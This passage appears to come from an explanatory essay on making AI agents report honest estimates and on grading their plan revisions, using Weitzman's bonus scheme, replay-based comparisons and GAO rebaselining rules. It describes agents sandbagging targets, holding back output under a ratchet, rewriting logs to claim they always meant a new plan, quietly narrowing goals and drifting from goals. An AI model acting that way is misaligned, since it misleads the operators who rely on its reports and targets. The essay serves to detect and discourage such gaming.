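Companies can also deliberately issue public earnings guidance low enough to beat. The American Accounting Association's research summary, *Budgetary Participation and Top Managers' Earnings Forecasts*, warns that biased forecasts can mislead investors. It suggests having budgets independently challenged and designing pay so that managers have less reason to build in slack.

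Language models may not share these habits. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2026), in *On humans and AI*, put people and models in the role of a finance chief at a company with a biased reporting policy that investors already see through. Dropping the policy might mislead investors for a while, yet the models favored truthful reporting more strongly than the people did. The dilemma was hypothetical and doesn't show how a model would behave after training that rewarded it for biasing its estimates.

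### Weitzman's bonus scheme

A better remedy than guessing who is padding is to make an honest target the most profitable one. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a scheme that Soviet planners introduced in 1971 for this purpose. The planners propose a target t₀ with a bonus B₀. The enterprise then chooses its own target t, and finally produces y. Its bonus is

B₀ + b(t − t₀) + a(y − t) if y is at least t,

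B₀ + b(t − t₀) − c(t − y) if y is below t.

Here b is the rate for raising the target, a the rate for exceeding it and c the penalty rate for falling short, with 0 < a < b < c. Suppose an agent knows it can fix 100 bugs, the proposed target is 80 with a bonus of 100, and a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3. The agent earns 120 if it keeps the target at 80, 140 if it promises 100, and 130 if it promises 110. Sandbagging earns it less because each fix above 80 adds 2 to the bonus if the agent promised it and only 1 if it didn't.

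When the agent is uncertain, let F(t) be the probability, by its own forecast, that output falls below t. Raising the target by one small unit earns b for certain. It also costs a if output ends above the target, because that unit no longer counts as a surplus, and c if output ends below. The expected gain is

b − a[1 − F(t)] − cF(t).

This shrinks as t rises, because c is larger than a, and the best target is where it reaches zero:

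F(t) = (b − a)/(c − a).

The best target is therefore the (b − a)/(c − a) quantile of the agent's own forecast. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, it is the median. With rates of 1, 2 and 6, it is the 20 percent quantile, a target the agent expects to reach 80 percent of the time. The operator chooses the safety margin by setting the rates. Weitzman recommends basing them on the real value of a promised unit, the real value of an unexpected one, and the real loss when a promised unit is not delivered.

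The scheme also works for time and cost, with y as the negative of the amount used. With rates of 1, 2 and 6, the agent's best target is a time it expects to stay within in 80 percent of runs. The scheme works less well for a single yes-or-no outcome, because the best target is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the chance of success exceeds (c − b)/(c − a). The Brier score gives much more information in that case.

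Jensen prefers to abolish targets in pay altogether and reward results at a constant rate. This removes the reason to lie, but it gives nobody a reason to forecast well, and Weitzman points out that planners need forecasts to coordinate. The two proposals are closer than they look. Apart from a constant, Weitzman's bonus equals

by − (b − a) × surplus − (c − b) × shortfall,

which is constant-rate pay for output, minus a penalty for forecasting error.

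Some of the formula's assumptions matter for agents. A worker who dislikes risk picks a lower target than the formula gives. A worker who can easily make up a shortfall with extra effort picks a higher one, because the burden of that effort replaces c.

The most serious problem is the ratchet effect, in which planners raise later targets after a good result. Weitzman left it out of his formal analysis, and Snowberger's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1977) began to study it with a two-period version. In lecture slides, Grigoriadis gives it as the reason the scheme failed in practice. If each extra unit produced now raises the next proposed target by *k* units, each unit above the current target earns *a* now and loses *bk* next time. With rates of 1, 2 and 3, the agent therefore gains by holding back once *k* is above one half. An operator can avoid this by setting an agent's proposed targets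 in advance or from other models' results, and never from the agent's own last performance.

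## Judging revised plans

Agents revise their plans as well as their estimates, and the two need different tests. An estimate predicts what will happen, so a grader can compare it with the outcome. Revising a plan means choosing what to do, and the choice is good if it raised the chance of success at the time. An agent that raises its chances from 30 to 55 percent has revised well, even though 45 percent of such runs will still fail.

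Scoring plans by how well they matched events would only reward tracking, because an agent that rewrites its plan after every step to describe what it has just done would get a perfect score.

### Four kinds of revision

Suppose the coding agent has to move a service to a new database within 100 steps. It recorded a plan to copy the data one row at a time, but its log later shows a different plan.

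| What happened | Example | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a better route to the same goal | It copies whole tables at once | Compare the chances of success under the old and new plans |
| A failure forced a change | The copying tool stops working | Compare the new plan with the other plans still available |
| The agent changed the goal | It moves only the busiest tables | Score the original goal, and check separately whether anyone approved the change |
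| The agent rewrote its account of the plan | Its log says it had always meant to copy whole tables | Check the locked record and give no credit |

When an agent is forced to change its plan, beating the old plan proves little, because the old plan's chance of success may be zero. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several replacements with each other, using 500 travel itineraries with one disruption, such as a cancelled flight, and 200 with several at once. On single disruptions, a method that repaired the existing plan was nearly as successful as a rival set-up and kept much more of the itinerary the traveller had accepted. An agent that discards its whole plan after a failure should therefore have to do better than a simple repair.

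A grader that looks only at the latest plan can easily miss rewritten accounts. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) instructs a judge model to rate how closely an agent followed its plan, and to use the new plan once the agent has explicitly revised it. This is reasonable for measuring whether agents do what they declare. But an agent that revised its plan just before every departure from it would get a perfect rating, so the grader also needs the original plan.

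### Running both plans from the same state

To isolate the value of a revision, a grader can run both plans from the point where the agent changed its mind:

1. Save the complete state just before the revision, including files, running programs and the agent's own history.
2. Run many continuations under the old plan and many under the new one, with the same remaining budget.
3. Compare the success rates, using the original success criterion.

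*Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) defines the planning advantage as the expected future reward under the new plan minus the expected future reward under the old one, both from the same context.

Suppose 12 of 40 continuations succeed under the old plan and 22 of 40 under the new one. The rates are 30 and 55 percent, a difference of 25 points. Its standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.55 × 0.45/40) = 0.107,

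so the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 46 points. The revision probably helped, but it is unclear how much. Narrowing the interval to 10 points either side would take about 180 continuations per plan. One continuation per plan would be almost useless. If the true rates are 30 and 55 percent, the two results are the same 48 percent of the time, and the old plan wins 13.5 percent of the time.

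A high risk of failure is not enough reason to change plans, because the alternative may be no better. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed agents' runs on household tasks and, from the same point, tried continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent.

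The result can depend on when the grader saves the state and whether agents may revise again later. If the grader saves the state after the agent has argued for the switch, the old-plan continuations start with a list of reasons to abandon the old plan. If agents may revise again, the test compares switching now with possibly switching later. Forbidding further revisions makes it a comparison of the two plans themselves, but the runs are less realistic.

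The grader also has to check that the restored state matches the original. Zhang and colleagues kept a replay only if it agreed with the original run at every step. In *RESCUE*, which tested simulated robot arms, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) turned off all random disturbances and checked that a restored robot repeated its original movements.

### A better target for estimates

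The new-plan continuations also estimate how likely an agent that has just switched is to succeed, which is the probability it should report. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) defines the true probability at any point in a run in the same way, by restarting the agent from that point.

A single outcome is a much noisier target than the success rate of many continuations. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.55, one agent says 0.6 and another says 0.8. The run succeeds 55 percent of the time, and whenever it does, the agent that said 0.8 gets the better Brier score despite having the worse estimate. If the grader uses the success rate of 40 continuations instead, the worse estimate scores better only about 2 percent of the time.

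This target preserves the incentive to be honest, because it ranks reports in the same order as their average Brier scores over all the continuations. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) uses the same kind of success rate as a target for training a model's confidence.

The continuations have to match what the agent was estimating. Before a switch, an agent's chance of success includes the possibility that it will find a better plan, so a grader scoring that earlier estimate should let the agent change plans. The results of restarts can also depend on facts the agent couldn't have known, such as the deleted file in the earlier example. A gap at one saved state therefore doesn't prove the estimate was bad, although honest reports still score best on average over many states.

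### Cost and environments that cannot be restored

If 60 steps remain, 80 continuations take up to 4,800 steps, or 48 times the budget of the original run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved effort by starting with four continuations per saved state and response, and running 16 only where the result was close to their threshold. A grader who wants to know whether an agent generally revises well can learn more by using the same 80 continuations to test ten revisions, with four continuations per plan, though this reveals little about any single revision.

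A virtual machine's state is fairly simple to copy. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes saving the machine's memory and disk together and giving each continuation a private copy, so they can't affect each other. But nobody can copy a live website or take back a sent email.

In such environments, the grader can toss a coin each time the agent proposes a revision to decide whether the agent may adopt it, then compare success rates between the two groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as 30 against 55 percent, the grader would need about 60 proposals per group. This comparison measures the average value of the agent's revisions, but the grader can't use it to judge any single revision.

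### Agents that ignore the plan

An agent may not follow the plan it is given. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent across four models and eight plan settings. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. When told to patch before reproducing the bug, one model, Devstral-small, still often reproduced it first. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised the success rate of every model.

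Partial compliance makes a new plan look less valuable than it is. Suppose agents follow the new plan in only 60 percent of its continuations and otherwise carry on as before. A difference of 25 points then implies a gain of 25/0.6, or about 42 points, in the continuations where they followed it. The grader shouldn't discard the other continuations, because an agent may abandon a plan when the run is going badly.

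This correction assumes that a plan has no effect on an agent that doesn't follow it. Liu and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than the other models, but its success rate fell substantially when the researchers removed the plan. The uncorrected difference is safer to use, as long as the grader reads it as the effect of giving the agent a plan.

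### Does replanning help?

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, came closest to the comparison described above. They paused each program while the agent that wrote it was running it, then let a reviewing model continue the program, edit the inputs to its next command, or replace the rest of it. Programs left unchanged solved 13 of 20 file-handling tasks. When reviewers had full freedom to revise, the programs solved 15 or 16 if the reviewers reasoned at length, and 10 to 13 if they answered quickly.

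These gains are uncertain because the tasks fall into only seven categories. The interval for the best result runs from 0 to 39 points. In a simulated set of apps, quick reviewers with full freedom solved 416 of 585 tasks, compared with 414 without revision, even though each replacement program also got a fresh allowance of requests.

Some revisions clearly helped. In one run, the original program read student records one at a time and reached the limit of 100 calls without finishing. A replacement that took over after the same first 88 calls and read the records in batches finished at call 94.

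Later revisions can also replace a good plan with one that fails. In two failed runs of a file-sorting task, reviewers replaced the program 71 and 62 times. When Ning and colleagues ran each replacement without further changes, 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 reached the goal. But forbidding further changes is not a general solution. Across 23 runs in which reviewers had replaced a program, keeping only the first revision cut the number of successes from 14 to 11.

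Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for this trade-off. Let p be the share of runs that fail without a change, r the share of those failures that the change rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

In a trial on household tasks, p was 0.89, r about 0.12 and d about 0.56, which gives a gain of 4.5 points. If only half the runs had been going to fail (p = 0.5), the same r and d would have given a loss of 22 points. The changes in this study were simple. A small model that predicted failure either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On question-answering tasks, one agent lost 25 points or more with these changes, although the model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.94.

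Comparing a new plan with an expert's plan is a weak substitute for comparing success rates. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) let agents replan once on 104 tasks on live websites. Success rose, but for plans in ordinary language, the share of human plan steps that exactly matched a step in the agents' plans fell from 61 to 56 percent. The study had no group that kept trying with the old plan, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempt.

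### Branches, triggers and timing

An agent can show foresight by writing alternative plans before it starts. For example, the database agent might write, "If fewer than half the tables have moved by step 40, restore the backup and export the data to files." A program should be able to check the trigger, and the agent should state how likely the trigger is to fire. Grading that probability with the Brier score discourages the agent from calling every possible problem likely. If the trigger fires, the grader can save the state and test whether the alternative is better than carrying on.

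Good triggers also prevent needless replanning. Paglieri and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model play two games, planning at every step, at various intervals, or never. It did best when it planned at an intermediate interval. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted what the agent expected. In one setting it replanned twice per episode on average, while agents using three other rules replanned 43 to 169 times for similar rewards.

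To judge the timing of a switch, the grader needs to know when the new plan became better, when an observer could have seen that it was better, and when switching stopped helping. In a given run, these might be steps 20, 45 and 60.

| Agent switches at | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Step 10 | Premature, because the old plan was still at least as good |
| Step 30 | Foresight |
| Step 50 | A useful reaction to visible evidence |
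| Step 70 | Too late |

Running continuations from several saved states can locate steps 20 and 60. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define a similar limit, the recoverability horizon, as the latest saved state from which at least one available response is still likely enough to succeed. With the required chance of success set at 50 percent, 14 of 66 failed robot runs had such a state if the robot could only continue, and 34 did if it could also use a scripted recovery. Whether an agent switches in time therefore depends on the alternatives available to it.

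For step 45, the grader needs a counterpart to the tracking baseline, such as a program that switches plans after three failed tests in a row. The grader can also use this program to measure the value of switching early. In a third set of 40 continuations, the agent keeps the old plan until the program would switch, then adopts the same new plan. If 17 succeed, compared with 12 under the old plan and 22 with the early switch, half the gain came from switching early. That half is 12.5 percentage points, but with so few continuations its interval runs from −9 to 34 points, so a grader would have to combine results from many revisions.

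The revisions being graded must include the harmful ones, because an agent that switches constantly will sometimes switch early by luck. The grader should also test some steps at which the agent kept its plan, because otherwise an agent that never switches can't be marked wrong.

### When the goal moves

Success rates are not comparable if the goal has changed. The database agent might raise its chance of success from 30 to 90 percent by deciding to move only the busiest tables, without getting any better at the original task.

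Agents can also depart from a goal without announcing it, which researchers call goal drift. *Technical Report* (2025) found some tendency to drift in every agent tested over more than 100,000 tokens of context. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer agents, told to maximize profit in a simulated stock market, kept to that goal well under pressure but often drifted when they took over a history from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Continuations from a saved state could inherit drift in the same way, whether they follow the old plan or the new one, which is another reason to score both plans against the original goal.

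Project managers call an official change of targets rebaselining. *Information Technology* (2008), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, estimates that agencies had rebaselined 48 percent of major federal computing projects, about half of those more than once. The most common reason was a change in requirements, objectives or scope. Rebaselining can be legitimate, but it can also hide overruns, because it resets measured cost growth to zero. For example, if a project starts with a budget of $100 million, gets a new baseline of $200 million and ends up costing $210 million, it is 5 percent over its current baseline but 110 percent over its original one.

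GAO's *Overtarget Baselines and Schedules* sets out when a reset is worthwhile. The contract should typically be 20 to 85 percent complete, with at least a year of work left, and projected growth of more than 15 percent may justify a reset. The request has to include the reasons the current plan is no longer feasible and how the contractor will prevent the same problems from recurring. Reporting continues against the old baseline until the new one is in place. GAO distinguishes a reset from ordinary replanning, which stays within the existing scope, schedule and cost.

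Without the original baseline, nobody can measure the total change in a plan. GAO's *Best Practice 10* warns that undocumented changes prevent accurate measurement against the original plan, and GAO's *Best Practices Checklist* recommends archiving the schedule the project actually followed, for comparison with the original. Congress now requires the Pentagon to report cost growth on major weapons programmes against both the original and the current baseline. However, agencies do not always follow such reporting rules. When GAO more recently reviewed 14 projects at the US nuclear security agency, seven had enough cost growth to require a notice, but only two of those had sent one.

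The percentages suit contracts that last years, but the same rules work for agents. The operator, not the agent, should approve a new goal, and the grader should keep the results for both the original and the new goal. The record for the database agent might then read: "Original goal, 70 percent estimate, failed. Reduced goal, approved at step 40, 90 percent estimate, succeeded."
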